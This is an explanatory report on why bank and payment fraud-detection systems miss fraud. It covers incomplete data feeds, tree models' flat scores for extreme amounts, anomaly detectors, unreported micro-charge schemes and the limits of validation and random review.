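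Metro introduced a daily check in December 2020. The source database now sends a record count with each batch, and the financial crime team gets an email if the accepted and rejected records don't add up to that count. The FCA considers that effective reconciliation from the start could have exposed the timestamp fault much sooner.

Based on the FCA's description, however, Metro's new check might well have balanced every day while the fault was active. The program never sent the skipped account records, so the check would not have counted them. The program did send the transactions, and although the monitoring system rejected them, the check includes rejected records in its total. Metro did find about 238,000 missing accounts in July 2019, when it compared full account lists.

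The five cases differ in how well a simple comparison of daily totals would work:

| Gap | Would comparing totals reveal it? |
|---|---|
| UBS: wires missing from a partial feed | Yes, if the count comes from the original payment systems and not from the feed |
| Metro: transactions rejected because the account was missing | Only if someone examines the number rejected |
| NatWest: cash recorded as cheques | Only with separate totals for each payment type |
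| Coinbase: addresses not matched to the lists | No, because every transaction arrived |
| TD: ACH payments left out on purpose | Only if the count includes types the bank chose to exclude |

A better test for mislabelled or incomplete records is to trace a sample of real payments through to the monitoring system. Tracing a single bag of Fowler Oldfield's cash would have shown that the system had recorded it as a cheque.

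A monitoring system can include almost every customer and still miss many transactions. An internal Metro paper from 2018 found that only 0.48% of customers were missing from the system, yet 10.8% of that March's transactions had failed to load. Some of these were internal bookkeeping entries that didn't need screening, which for years obscured how many customer payments were also being rejected. Staff only occasionally opened the folders where the system put rejected transactions. Junior employees raised the problem repeatedly, and in January 2018 a senior committee agreed to review it, but then removed the action from its minutes because nobody had yet substantiated the concern. After Metro fixed the timestamp fault, rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019 to 438 in August, so a simple chart of rejections would have been hard to ignore.

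The checks can also be faulty. When Metro rescreened its lost transactions, a coding error left out more than 1,400 customers and 4,000 alerts. An audit later caught the error. UBS's manual report undercounted the value of wires for roughly two years.

Rescreening gives some idea of what the systems missed. Metro rescreened 46.7 million missed transactions and filed 153 new suspicious activity reports, having already filed 1,403 about customers in the same group. Coinbase rescreened 30.4 million and filed 2,708. The great majority of the missed payments were evidently unremarkable, and Metro's other controls had already caught many of the suspicious customers. The new reports came very late. Metro's system couldn't load old transactions, so the bank had to recreate its rules separately, and it finished in March 2022, almost six years after the system went live. Coinbase filed its last report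 in January 2025, when even the newest missed transaction was 33 months old.

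## How a model scores an event unlike its training data

A payment that would look absurd to a person can still get an ordinary score, even when the detection system receives every field correctly. Most fraud models are supervised, meaning that they learn from past payments labelled fraudulent or honest, and they are trained only to tell those two groups apart. A model trained mostly on £200 electronics orders placed at night becomes good at recognising such orders. It isn't trained to give strange payments a high score, because no label records strangeness.

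According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), gradient boosting is still the dominant approach in deployed anti-money-laundering systems. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which are particularly weak at handling values larger than any in their training data.

### Why £6,000 and £26 million can get the same score

A decision tree puts each payment through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is above £5,000. During training, an algorithm tries many cut-off points and keeps the ones that best separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Each payment ends up in a group called a leaf, and all payments in the same leaf get the same score.

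A hypothetical decision tree uses only the payment amount, and its highest split is at £5,000. Its training data contained 2,000 payments above £5,000, 40 of them fraudulent, so the leaf for those payments has a score of 40/2,000, or 2%. New payments of £6,000 and £26 million both fall in this leaf, so both score 2%.

A higher split would have helped only if fraud had been noticeably more or less common among the larger payments. No useful split could lie above the largest payment in the training data, so if that was £40,000, the algorithm had no way to learn that £26 million is different. More trees don't solve this. A boosted model bases its score on the sum

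F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)

and above the highest split in any of the trees every term is constant, so the total is constant too. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) describes the same limit for tree models in general: they use the leaf's value however far the new point lies from the training data.

A flat score can be high or low, depending on the training data. If most payments above £5,000 had been fraudulent, the £26 million would have scored high too. The risk of missing a fraud is greatest where nearly all the large payments in the training data were honest, as house purchases and payrolls usually are. Other features may also raise the score, such as the ratio of a payment to the account's usual amount. But that ratio has a highest split of its own, so it may raise the score no more for a payment 100,000 times the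 usual size than for one 30 times the usual size.

*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a gradient-boosting model that set alarm thresholds for a phone network. On the network's most stressed day, one input reached 15.3, when its highest value in training had been 7.5. The model's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was −12.46 for one threshold and −113.44 for another. These predictions were far too high, so the error can go in either direction. Neural networks were more accurate, which the paper attributes to their smoother response. These results come from one extreme day on one network.

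### Capped amounts and empty histories

Designers sometimes clip extreme values before the model receives them, as Nguyen and colleagues did with amounts. With a cap of £5,000, payments of £6,000 and £26 million both reach the model as £5,000, so no model, including a neural network, can distinguish them by amount. Retraining can't fix this, because the clipping happens before training.

*Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) describes trees that fit a sloping line in each leaf instead of a constant. Such a line could give an absurd prediction for a value far outside the training range, so the method records the range of each predictor it uses and keeps new predictions within the corresponding limits. This cap is sensible when an extreme prediction does more harm than a cautious one, but in fraud detection the out-of-range value may be the best evidence available.

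Rescaling has a milder effect because it shrinks the differences between amounts without erasing them. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model that converts amounts to a logarithmic scale, because a few payments are vastly larger than the rest. In base-10 logarithms, £6,000 becomes 3.8 and £26 million becomes 7.4, so an amount more than 4,000 times as large gets a value less than twice as large. The model also gives shared identifiers to new or rarely seen entities in its largest categories. If merchants are among these, the model may be unable to distinguish a shop that opened yesterday from many other obscure shops.

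New accounts raise a similar problem because a feature that compares a payment with the customer's usual spending needs a value even when the customer has no past spending. A common solution is to fill in the average for all customers. Suppose that average is £1,200 a month. An account that opens in the morning and receives £1,500 by lunchtime looks unremarkable, although the bank doesn't know what is normal for this customer.

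The drawback of filling in zeros is that a new account can look the same as an established one that has been briefly inactive. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, calculate totals from the hour, day and week before each transaction. These totals are zero for an account's first transaction, but also for a transaction by a customer of ten years who has made no transactions for a week. Adding the account's age as a feature would separate the two.

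### Looking for rarity instead

Anomaly detection needs no fraud labels. It learns what most events look like and gives high scores to those that differ. Some methods measure how rare each value is, or how far an event lies from its nearest neighbours. Autoencoders compress each event into a few numbers and try to rebuild it, on the assumption that they will rebuild unusual events badly. A £26 million payment into a nearly unused account should get a high score from most of these methods, unless someone has capped the amount used in scoring.

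The trouble is how much company it would have. At a bank with 10 million accounts, something that happens to one account in 100,000 on a given day happens to 100 accounts every day. If the bank tracks 200 independent measures of this kind, it gets

10,000,000 × (1/100,000) × 200 = 20,000 alerts a day

and nearly all of them concern honest customers who have sold a house, gone abroad or bought a horse. Requiring two rare signs at once would cut this to about 20 accounts a day. Real measures overlap, so the true number would be higher, and an account that was wildly abnormal on one measure and normal on the rest would drop off the list.

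Anomaly detectors can score harmless but rare accounting entries above real anomalies. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) tested nine detectors on a synthetic public ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalous. For five of the detectors, between 96 and 99 of the 100 highest-scoring entries were legitimate ones that involved one of 17 rarely used accounts. Only 577 of the ledger's normal entries involved those accounts.

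A detector can also look excellent while finding almost only one kind of anomaly. The same researchers planted five types of anomaly in real company ledgers. On the largest ledger, three detectors each placed about 98 anomalies in their top 100, but nearly 96 of those were postings to an account the company had never used. The main encoding gave every account code its own column, so an unfamiliar code stood out. But it represented the contra account, the other account in each posting, only by how often that account appeared. No detector's top 100 entries included more than 15% of the unfamiliar contra accounts on any ledger. Both types involve an account nobody had used before, so they would probably look equally odd to a person.

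Some events are unusual only in context. *PersonaAgent* (2026), a paper on Visa's systems, points out that a merchant category can look normal overall but behave differently in one location. To find such cases, a detector has to examine combinations of features. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features, and most of them are rare and innocent.

Nationwide's auditors ranked events by how extreme they were instead of just counting them as rare. Doing the same would help a detector, but the auditors had already chosen the right measure, and a detector with hundreds of features has no obvious way to choose one.

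### Tests on unfamiliar kinds of fraud

Ordinary tests make it hard to judge whether a detector works on new types of fraud, because the fraud in the test data usually resembles the fraud in the training data. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 detectors on 61 datasets that range well beyond payments. In one experiment on tabular data, the researchers kept some types of anomaly out of training and gradually raised the share of these unfamiliar types in the test from none to all.

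They first compared the detectors on familiar types of anomaly, using a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds and runs from 0 to 1. When only 1% of the anomalies in the training data had labels, a specialised detector called DevNet scored 0.555 and CatBoost, a gradient-boosting model, scored 0.521. With every anomaly labelled, CatBoost rose to 0.883 and DevNet only to 0.722. The median detector that used no labels scored 0.365, so labels are valuable when the fraud is of a known kind.

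The ranking of methods changed on unfamiliar types of anomaly. When the researchers trained detectors on obvious anomalies and tested them on subtle ones, DevNet and similar methods performed best at first but got much worse as unfamiliar types became more common. On one dataset, DevNet gave high scores to the kinds of anomaly it had been trained on and almost zero to the others. Gradient boosting held up better, as did tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many other tables. Detectors that model only normal data performed steadily, but generally no better than basic methods that don't use labels.

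The reverse setup, in which researchers train detectors on subtle anomalies and test them on extreme ones, is the closest to the £26 million case. In that test, GANomaly, which models only normal data, improved as the share of unfamiliar anomalies rose. This supports running an anomaly detector as a backup for extreme events, but GANomaly's weak results elsewhere are a reason not to rely on it for everything.

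Nahimana and Gaba compared the approaches on money laundering, using 9.5 million synthetic transactions with 17 types of laundering. They trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones without holding any type back, so their results apply to familiar types of laundering. The test period contained about 1,697 laundering transactions among 1.43 million. The table shows what each detector found at the threshold its designers chose. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the published rates.

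| Detector | Alerts | Laundering transactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (gradient boosting) | 72 | 64 |
| Combined model | 65 | 59 |
| Autoencoder | about 161 | about 43 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local density) | about 154 | about 24 |
| Isolation forest (isolates unusual points) | about 128 | about 1 |
| Simple rule on large or cross-border payments | about 152,000 | 525 |

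The combined model took the scores of three supervised models and three anomaly detectors and learned how much weight to give each. It gave the anomaly scores almost none, because they added little on this data. That is reasonable for known laundering. But if the weights come from labelled cases, an anomaly detector gets weight only for helping to catch fraud that was already labelled, and the weights don't reflect its value against new fraud. A bank that wants protection against new fraud may therefore do better to give the anomaly detector a small alert quota of its own.

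The supervised model in Nahimana and Gaba's study caught at most 56% of laundering transactions above 50,000 currency units, since it missed 51 of them and caught only 64 laundering transactions of any size. These figures don't support their claim that the model reliably captured laundering above that amount.

Feedback from reviewers has a similar limit. In the ledger study, a simulated auditor checked 100 entries in four rounds, and the detector retrained on the verdicts after each round. This raised the average number of anomalies found from 40.0 to 68.3, but it raised the average number of anomaly types found only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The auditor examined entries the detector had ranked highly, so the detector mostly learned to find more anomalies of the types it was already finding.

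Better features can matter more than the choice of detector. One type of anomaly in that ledger was a "cross-linked clearing", where an entry settles an earlier entry that it doesn't match. A supervised model whose training labels included this type ranked none of the 20 cases in its top 1,000 entries. Gronewald and colleagues then counted the fields in which each entry differed from the one it settled, and all 20 ranked in the top 1,000. This check compared two entries, as an accountant would, while the detectors scored each row separately.

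People can also find new fraud by looking at the right plot of the data. In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) plotted real card data from a financial institution using four features, including the number of different amounts each card had paid and the number of different gaps between its payments. Users circled the outliers. One card had made 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 to one small merchant, about three minutes apart. The institution had considered these payments honest but later confirmed they were fraud.

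The exercise uncovered three new patterns, two of which the institution's experts judged fraudulent or highly suspicious. Those two included hundreds of fraudulent payments that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Of these tests, this one provides the best evidence that people can see what a trained classifier misses, but the people in it were looking at a plot of very many cards at once rather than reviewing payments one by one.

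Familiar fraud also changes, and researchers have designed for that for years. The 2018 card-fraud system described earlier gave part of its weight to a model trained on the latest verdicts. Retraining has since become much faster. Stripe says it can launch an upgraded model within an hour instead of a day or two. But retraining may recover only part of what a model loses. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked an isolation forest on fraud data over four periods, and the model's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained version reached 0.22 in the last period.

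Supervised models can lose more performance. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), average precision dropped from 0.925 in validation to 0.537 on a later period. Illicit transactions had become rarer, which alone lowers average precision, but a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853. Change can also be abrupt. One production payment stream in *SR-Fraud* (2026) had 38 to 90 fraud cases a week for seven weeks, then 235 in the eighth.

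### Models trained on billions of payments

Payment companies now train large models on raw payment histories, much as language models are trained on text. They hope that a model that has learned ordinary spending in detail will need fewer fraud labels and handle new situations better. *CADENCE* (2026) describes one such model, PRAGMA, whose developers trained it on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and then adapted it to fraud detection and other tasks.

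Visa's TREASURE is the best documented. Visa trained it on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders to predict the details of each card's next payment. It gives a range of likely amounts, not just a single estimate, so in principle it can measure how surprising any payment is. If the predicted amount were about £50, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural logarithm scale, a payment of £26 million would be 13 standard deviations too high. A decision tree whose highest split on amount is £5,000 can't measure this, because it treats all amounts above £5,000 the same.

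Visa's main result, however, comes from a different output, a flag for abnormal behaviour that the model learned from past examples. Yeh and colleagues report that, in an offline test on the final month of data, the model beat the deployed system by 111% on an undisclosed internal measure. A version trained only to predict the flag beat it by 96%, so learning to predict ordinary purchases contributed a fairly small part of the gain.

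TREASURE also shows how unpredictable honest customers are. Its top prediction for the next merchant was right 14% of the time, the best result of the versions tested. When most purchases are at least slightly surprising, surprise alone is a poor reason to block one. Another Visa model, *TransactionGPT* (2025), also detected anomalies better than a production model.

Stripe trained its payments model on tens of billions of transactions and says the model raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". In these attacks, thieves make many small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. The 64% figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 30% to 49% or from 60% to 98%. Card testing was also a familiar problem, which Stripe's earlier models had already cut by 80% over two years.

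*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payments company Ant International, provides more relevant evidence about unfamiliar events. Adapting an existing model to a new business improved the company's business metric by 34.5% compared with training the same design from scratch, so training on other payments does help in a new setting. However, a new business is not a new type of fraud, and Visa's test on a later month doesn't separate new types from old ones. These models are probably better than their predecessors at most fraud detection, but the published gains are little help in predicting how they would score a payment like Customer A's.

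### When the shopper is an AI agent

Many fraud features are based on the assumption that the shopper is a person. People sleep, hesitate and rarely make payments exactly three minutes apart, so a machine-like rhythm has been useful evidence of fraud. Cordeiro and colleagues built their features around such repetition, and Nahimana and Gaba include measures of night-time activity and "automation-like tempo".

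An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, can behave this way for legitimate reasons. A customer might ask one to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, or to watch prices overnight and order from six shops at 4 a.m. The agent may also connect from a data centre rather than the customer's home, which weakens checks on location and device. A bank that keeps its old model will block some of these purchases, but if it retrains the model to accept them, it loses some of the evidence that exposed malicious bots.

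Both kinds of traffic are growing. Visa (2025) cites a 4,700% increase in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites, although this counts visits rather than purchases. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that malicious bots started 25% more transactions over six months, and 40% more in the United States. These figures don't measure how much accuracy fraud models have lost.

In October 2025, Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with the internet company Cloudflare. An AI agent that Visa has approved attaches a cryptographic signature to its messages, and the merchant checks it. The protocol also lets the agent pass on information about the customer, because merchants might otherwise not know who is behind the purchase, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. PayPal and Google have proposed a similar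 protocol, according to Digital Transactions' *Visa Launches Trusted Agent, an Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

A signature can establish which agent sent a request, but not that the customer wanted this particular laptop or that nobody tricked the agent into buying it. A thief could also give a stolen card number to a genuine agent. Merchants have a reason to be lenient, too, because Visa's *Security and Trust* notes that blocking an authorised agent "forfeits a sale". Still, signatures could give fraud models new data to learn from, such as how often a particular agent's purchases end in disputes.

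### Hard limits beside the model

A hard limit is a rule that applies whatever score the model gives, like Nationwide's rule for payments above £1 million. Such a rule needs no examples of past fraud and, for the payment types it covers, works as well at £26 million as at £1.1 million. Tree-based models are weakest on payments this large. Limits can also cover speed. When card-testing attacks increased, Stripe improved its models and added dozens of limits on how many requests its systems accept.

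Banks could apply the same idea to every feature by flagging any payment with a value above the highest in the training data. This would produce few alerts. If new payments resemble old ones, the chance that a new payment's value exceeds the largest of n earlier values is 1/(n + 1). With 100 million payments in the training data and 10 million new ones a day, each feature would produce an alert about once every ten days. With 200 features, there would be about 20 alerts a day, compared with 20,000 for the one-in-100,000 oddities.

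The real number would be higher because spending habits and prices change. A single mistaken entry of £1 billion in the training data would also make the check useless for amounts. The bank would need separate maximums for personal accounts and large employers.

Researchers are trying to build a similar warning into the model itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes trees whose uncertainty estimates grow as an event gets further from the training data. A bank could send the most uncertain cases to a reviewer even when their fraud scores are low.

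Broad hard limits produce many false alarms. The simple rule in Nahimana and Gaba's test flagged all transactions above a high amount and all those between banks in different countries. It found 525 laundering transactions, but with 151,939 false alarms, or 289 for each one found. The model found only 64, at an extremely strict threshold. When it flagged 5% of transactions, it found 34% of the laundering, while the rule flagged almost 11% and found 31%. The model is clearly better at finding ordinary laundering, so the case for hard limits depends on events that its training data doesn't cover.

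Even a narrow limit can make someone who has just sold a house wait for the money, and the bank needs staff available to release it. Criminals who learn the limit can keep their payments below it, so a bank also needs limits on totals over several days. It must maintain all of these limits, or they can be forgotten, as TD's cash rules were.

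## Unreported fraud and the limits of validation

Card-fraud labels come mostly from customers' disputes, so if nobody disputes a fraudulent payment, the bank's records show it as legitimate. A model trained on those records learns to approve similar payments, and its testers count each approval as correct because they check it against the same records. A system can therefore pass these tests and still miss a whole class of fraud.

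Fraud can go unnoticed even when the system receives complete payment data and the fraud is neither new nor extreme. In one small example, a card's run of $0.99 payments looked legitimate in the institution's records until people saw them on a plot.

### Charges too small to dispute

In March 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, asked a court to stop a scheme that it said had run since at least 2006. According to the *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), unknown people abroad had charged more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards between 20 cents and $10 each, usually only once.

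ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* gives more exact figures from the FTC of $9.5 million charged to 1.35 million cards, or about $7 a card. It reports that cardholders noticed only 78,724 of the charges and left about 94% uncontested. The 78,724 figure probably counts complaints, since nobody can count the people who noticed a charge but didn't complain. The FTC believes that most people who noticed gave up. The phone number on their statement was either disconnected or led to a recording that asked for a message, and nobody called back.

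These are allegations. The court froze the defendants' assets pending a trial, and the FTC points out that a complaint is not a finding that anyone broke the law. But Alexsandr Bernik of California got 70 months in prison for a similar, smaller scheme, in which he put tens of thousands of charges of $9 to $15 on American Express accounts.

The fraud appeared on each card as a single small payment to an unfamiliar American company. To set up the company, the fraudsters copied the tax number of a real business, chose a name similar to that business's and rented a virtual office near it. They listed an identity theft victim as the owner, after checking that the victim had good credit. They also logged in to the payment processors' websites from internet addresses near the virtual office.

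The merchants' payments looked much stranger. The FTC found 116 fake merchant accounts, so the average account charged about 11,600 cards, nearly all of them once and none for more than $10. The merchants' websites advertised goods such as electronics and office supplies. Anyone who looked at an electronics shop's sales would be puzzled to see thousands of customers, hardly any of whom came back or spent more than $10. The proceeds also went to bank accounts in the names of 16 other companies, one of which had at least 71 accounts.

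The processor First Data handled 110 of the 116 merchant accounts, so it held most of the payment records needed to see the pattern. It cooperated with the FTC's investigation but would not discuss changes to how it vets merchants.

Even the few complaints should have been enough to end the scheme sooner. If all 78,724 had reached the processors as chargebacks, the merchants' dispute rate would have been 5.8%, nearly 60 times the rate of about 1 in 1,000 that Stripe gives for online fraud. Each fake merchant would have had about 680 disputes on average. It isn't clear why the scheme lasted as long as it did. Some card issuers may have refunded such small sums themselves without telling the network, as Stripe says issuers sometimes do today. Spreading the charges over so many merchants and four years would also have kept the number of disputes at each merchant fairly low at any given time.

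Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITBusiness.ca that most fraud detection systems "won't detect anything under $10". This may have been a reasonable choice for a single bank, because investigating a $7 charge can easily cost more than $7.

The case is poor evidence that a human looking at an individual payment would have caught the fraud. Cardholders know better than any reviewer what they have bought, yet about 16 out of 17 did not dispute the charge. People did better once they shared their experiences. The FTC's memorandum cites a *Boston Globe* web article from January 2009, 14 months before the lawsuit, about complaint boards full of customers who had found a charge of about 25 cents from "Adele Services", one of the fake merchants.

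### What a model learns from missing reports

A model trained on disputes estimates the chance that a payment is both fraudulent and reported. For a payment with features x, this is

P(reported fraud | x) = P(fraud | x) × P(reported | fraud, x)

Suppose a model could identify the FTC's micro-charges perfectly. The first term on the right would be 100% and the second about 5.8%, so the model would score these payments 6 out of 100. Stripe's default rule blocks payments at 75, so it would allow them even though they were certain to be fraudulent. The score would still accurately forecast the chance of a dispute.

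The same labels would give a perfect detector a precision of only 5.8%. If it flagged all 1.35 million charges, the testers would count 78,724 as frauds and the other 1,271,276 as false alarms. A team would probably choose a worse model that ignored small charges over this detector.

Missing reports do less damage when they are random. If every fraud had the same 50% chance of being reported, scores would come out about half as high as they should, but the riskiest payments would still rank at the top. Measured recall would be roughly right too, because the reported frauds would be a fair sample of all frauds. The trouble comes when some kinds of fraud are much less likely to be reported than others, as in this invented test on past payments:

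| | Purchases over $100 | Charges under $10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frauds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reported by customers | 900 | 60 | 960 |
| Flagged by the model | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Both reported and flagged | 720 | 0 | 720 |

The testers see only the reported frauds, so they measure a recall of 720 out of 960, or 75%. The actual recall is 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. If the model improved until it flagged every large fraud, measured recall would rise to 94%, but actual recall would rise only to 50%.

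### Labels that arrive late or only for some payments

Cardholders who do report fraud may take weeks to do so, since many notice a charge only when they read a statement. Suppose a bank retrains its model on 1 April, using payments up to 31 March, and customers have so far disputed only half of March's frauds. The other half go into the training data labelled as legitimate payments. If the bank also tests the model on March's payments, it counts a correct alert on any of those undisputed frauds as a false alarm.

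The bank can wait until most disputes have arrived, for example by using only payments at least three months old. But then the model learns nothing about the latest fraud, and fraud can surge within a week, as it did in the payment stream described earlier.

Investigators' verdicts arrive sooner than disputes but mostly cover flagged payments. This matters most in transaction monitoring, where there are no disputes to reveal fraud that the alerts missed. If a bank trains a new model on its old cases, the model mainly learns to repeat the old system's alerts. At Nationwide, a model trained this way would have treated most of Customer A's early furlough payments as normal, because they triggered no alert. The reviewer who cleared the account in July 2020 would also have added a wrong label to the training data.

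A declined purchase can't lead to a chargeback, so the bank often never finds out whether the purchase was legitimate. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, it will train its next model to repeat the current model's mistakes. One solution is to approve a small random share of the payments it would normally block, perhaps 1%, and give each of those outcomes 100 times the weight. The bank loses some money to fraud this way, but it can estimate how many honest customers the system turns away.

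### Nineteen million subscriptions

A much larger case suggests that small charges can add up to large losses. In November 2025, police in several countries arrested 18 people in Operation Chargeback. According to Eurojust (2025), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, the suspects set up fake online subscriptions to dating, pornography and streaming services and charged them to other people's credit cards between 2016 and 2021. They allegedly kept the payments below €50 a month, gave them obscure descriptions and caused at least €300 million in losses.

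CDE Almería's *Operation Chargeback*, which reproduces an announcement from the EU police agency Europol, reports around 19 million subscriptions and more than 4.3 million cardholders. Prosecutors in the German city of Koblenz used somewhat lower numbers when they charged nine people in August 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Betrug mit Kreditkartendaten*, a news agency report, gives the prosecutors' figures as more than 18 million subscriptions, three million cardholders and €260 million.

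In card data, a monthly payment to a streaming service looks very ordinary. Some cardholders may also have been too embarrassed to ask their bank about a pornography site. Each month without a dispute would then have made the next payment look safer, because customers normally know a merchant they have paid repeatedly without complaint. Some systems don't score the later payments at all, as with subscriptions billed through Stripe.

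The obvious oddity on the merchants' side was that their websites had, on paper, attracted millions of subscribers in 193 countries, even though the suspects allegedly built them so that search engines could not list them and visitors needed a direct link. Shell companies, mostly registered in Britain and Cyprus, spread the payments around, which reduced the risk of chargebacks and detection. The suspects bought these companies ready-made, with fake directors and identity documents.

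However, prosecutors say some of the people who could see the merchants' side were part of the scheme. Five of the nine accused were senior employees of payment service providers, the firms that processed the merchants' card payments. They allegedly knew about the fake subscriptions and let the networks use their systems anyway. Three others are accused of getting the shell companies accepted as clients, and the last of teaching the networks how to win over a provider. If this is true, an alert might have gone to somebody who had been paid to ignore it, so the case is weak evidence of whether a well-run provider would have spotted the merchants.

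The case is more informative about the cardholders' banks, which had to approve the charges and mostly saw them one card at a time, but even here the evidence is mixed. Losses of €300 million on 19 million subscriptions come to about €16 each, less than a third of one €50 payment, so many subscriptions must have charged far less than €50 or collected nothing. Prosecutors say the group tried to take another €750 million and failed for various reasons. Fraud systems may have stopped some of those charges, and others may have failed because a card had expired.

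The courts have not settled what happened. On 29 October 2026 the Koblenz regional court released all nine accused from custody, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Nachermittlungen zu Kreditkartenbetrug*. The court said it could not establish a strong suspicion against them without extensive further investigation. Rhein-Zeitung's *Millionenbetrug* (2026) reported the next day that prosecutors were contesting the releases.

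The allegations also show how hard it can be to label such payments. Prosecutors say the group got its card data partly through subscription traps, which trick people into signing up. A bank that hears from such a customer may have trouble telling a stolen card from a subscription the customer regrets. More than five years after the alleged scheme ended, nobody has conclusively labeled these 18 or 19 million cases.

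### What validation measures

Validation tests how well a model predicts labels, usually on average and on payments much like those it was built on. A model that fails is probably bad, but passing is little evidence that it catches fraud that rarely gets labeled. A model can also pass while doing poorly on some labeled fraud.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 correctly labelled frauds. All but one average £200, and the last is a payment of £26 million. A model that catches 90% of the ordinary frauds and misses the huge one has a recall of 90%. Catching the huge one would raise recall by a hundredth of a percentage point. Measured by value, the model catches only about 6% of the fraud.

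Testers should also report recall by value, but that figure depends almost entirely on one payment. If the test period ends the day before the £26 million payment arrives, recall by value is also 90%. Most test periods contain no such payment, so the result would usually be reassuring without showing whether the system can catch one.

Splitting the results by type of fraud helps if each type has enough cases. If a test includes only five examples of a rare fraud, a model that catches just 55% of such frauds still has a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With only one example, it has a 55% chance of a perfect result, so that result is almost no evidence that the model catches this type reliably.

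Testers can make up cases for extreme events. They could copy the record of a nearly unused personal account, add a £26 million credit and see what the system does. This takes minutes, needs no fraud labels and would expose both the flat scores of decision trees and a rule that leaves out BACS. But somebody has to think of the case. Testers at First Data could easily have thought of a £26 million payment, but a 25-cent one is less obvious.

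In 2026, the Federal Reserve and other regulators issued new guidance on model risk, replacing guidance from 2011. They also rescinded a 2021 statement on models used to comply with anti-money-laundering law, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance should cover a bank's gradient-boosted fraud model, judging by Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

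Comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, as the guidance recommends, works well for a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, because the bank knows who paid. In fraud detection the bank knows only the outcomes that somebody reported or investigated, so it can follow the guidance and still get the 75% in the table above. Banks are also under little pressure to go further. *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (regreport.info, 2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Other rules still apply, including New York's testing requirements for transaction monitoring.

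### Reviewing a random sample of what nobody flagged

The most direct way to look for unreported fraud is to review a random sample of unflagged events, as some institutions already do. Because the sample doesn't depend on the fraud score or on a complaint, institutions can use it to estimate how much fraud the system misses. The reviews also provide labels for training the next model on events the old one didn't select.

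The weakness of random review is the number of cases it takes. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 unflagged events and find no fraud. If a share p of all unflagged events is fraudulent, the chance of finding none in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

A sample of 3,000 unflagged events with no fraud can't rule out a miss rate of 0.1%, which would mean 100,000 misses in 100 million unflagged events, though the true number could be zero. Stripe's figure for the fraud rate in online payments is also about 0.1%, so the system could be missing as much fraud as the industry normally knows about.

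| Unflagged events reviewed, no fraud found | Highest plausible fraud rate | Misses this allows in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 3,000 cases in the first row takes 500 hours, and reviewing the 300,000 in the last row takes 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 reviewers. If the system misses 1,000 frauds in 100 million events, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one of them.

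All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every fraud they see. If they recognise only half, the plausible rates double. They might recognise almost no fraudulent micro-charges, since a $7 payment to a company with a working website looks legitimate. To identify these, the reviewer would have to ask the cardholder about the specific charge. This should work better than waiting for a complaint, because answering a question takes less effort than starting a dispute.

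A bank can get more from the same number of reviews by concentrating them where labels are scarce or a miss would be expensive. Suppose one million of the 100 million events are payments into accounts less than a month old. A clean sample of 3,000 from that group limits the plausible misses there to about 1,000, but it doesn't limit the misses among the other 99 million. The bank can sample very small charges and payments to new merchants separately. It can check all of the month's largest payments because there are few of them.

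A processor can also sample merchants instead of payments. Suppose one had 100,000 merchants and 10 billion payments over four years, including the FTC's 116 fake merchants and their 1.35 million charges. A random sample of 3,000 payments would have about a one-in-three chance of including any of the fake charges, and a reviewer who saw one would probably approve it. With a random sample of 3,000 merchants, the chance of including at least one fake merchant would be 97%. Checking a merchant takes longer than checking a payment, but the reviewer would see an electronics shop that had charged thousands of strangers a few dollars each and had almost no repeat customers.

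## Rare fraud and the choice of alert threshold

A bank with complete data and perfect labels would still have to let some fraud through. Fraud is so rare that any alert threshold low enough to catch nearly all of it also stops many honest payments. Beyond a certain point, lowering the threshold costs the bank more in blocked honest payments than it saves in prevented fraud.

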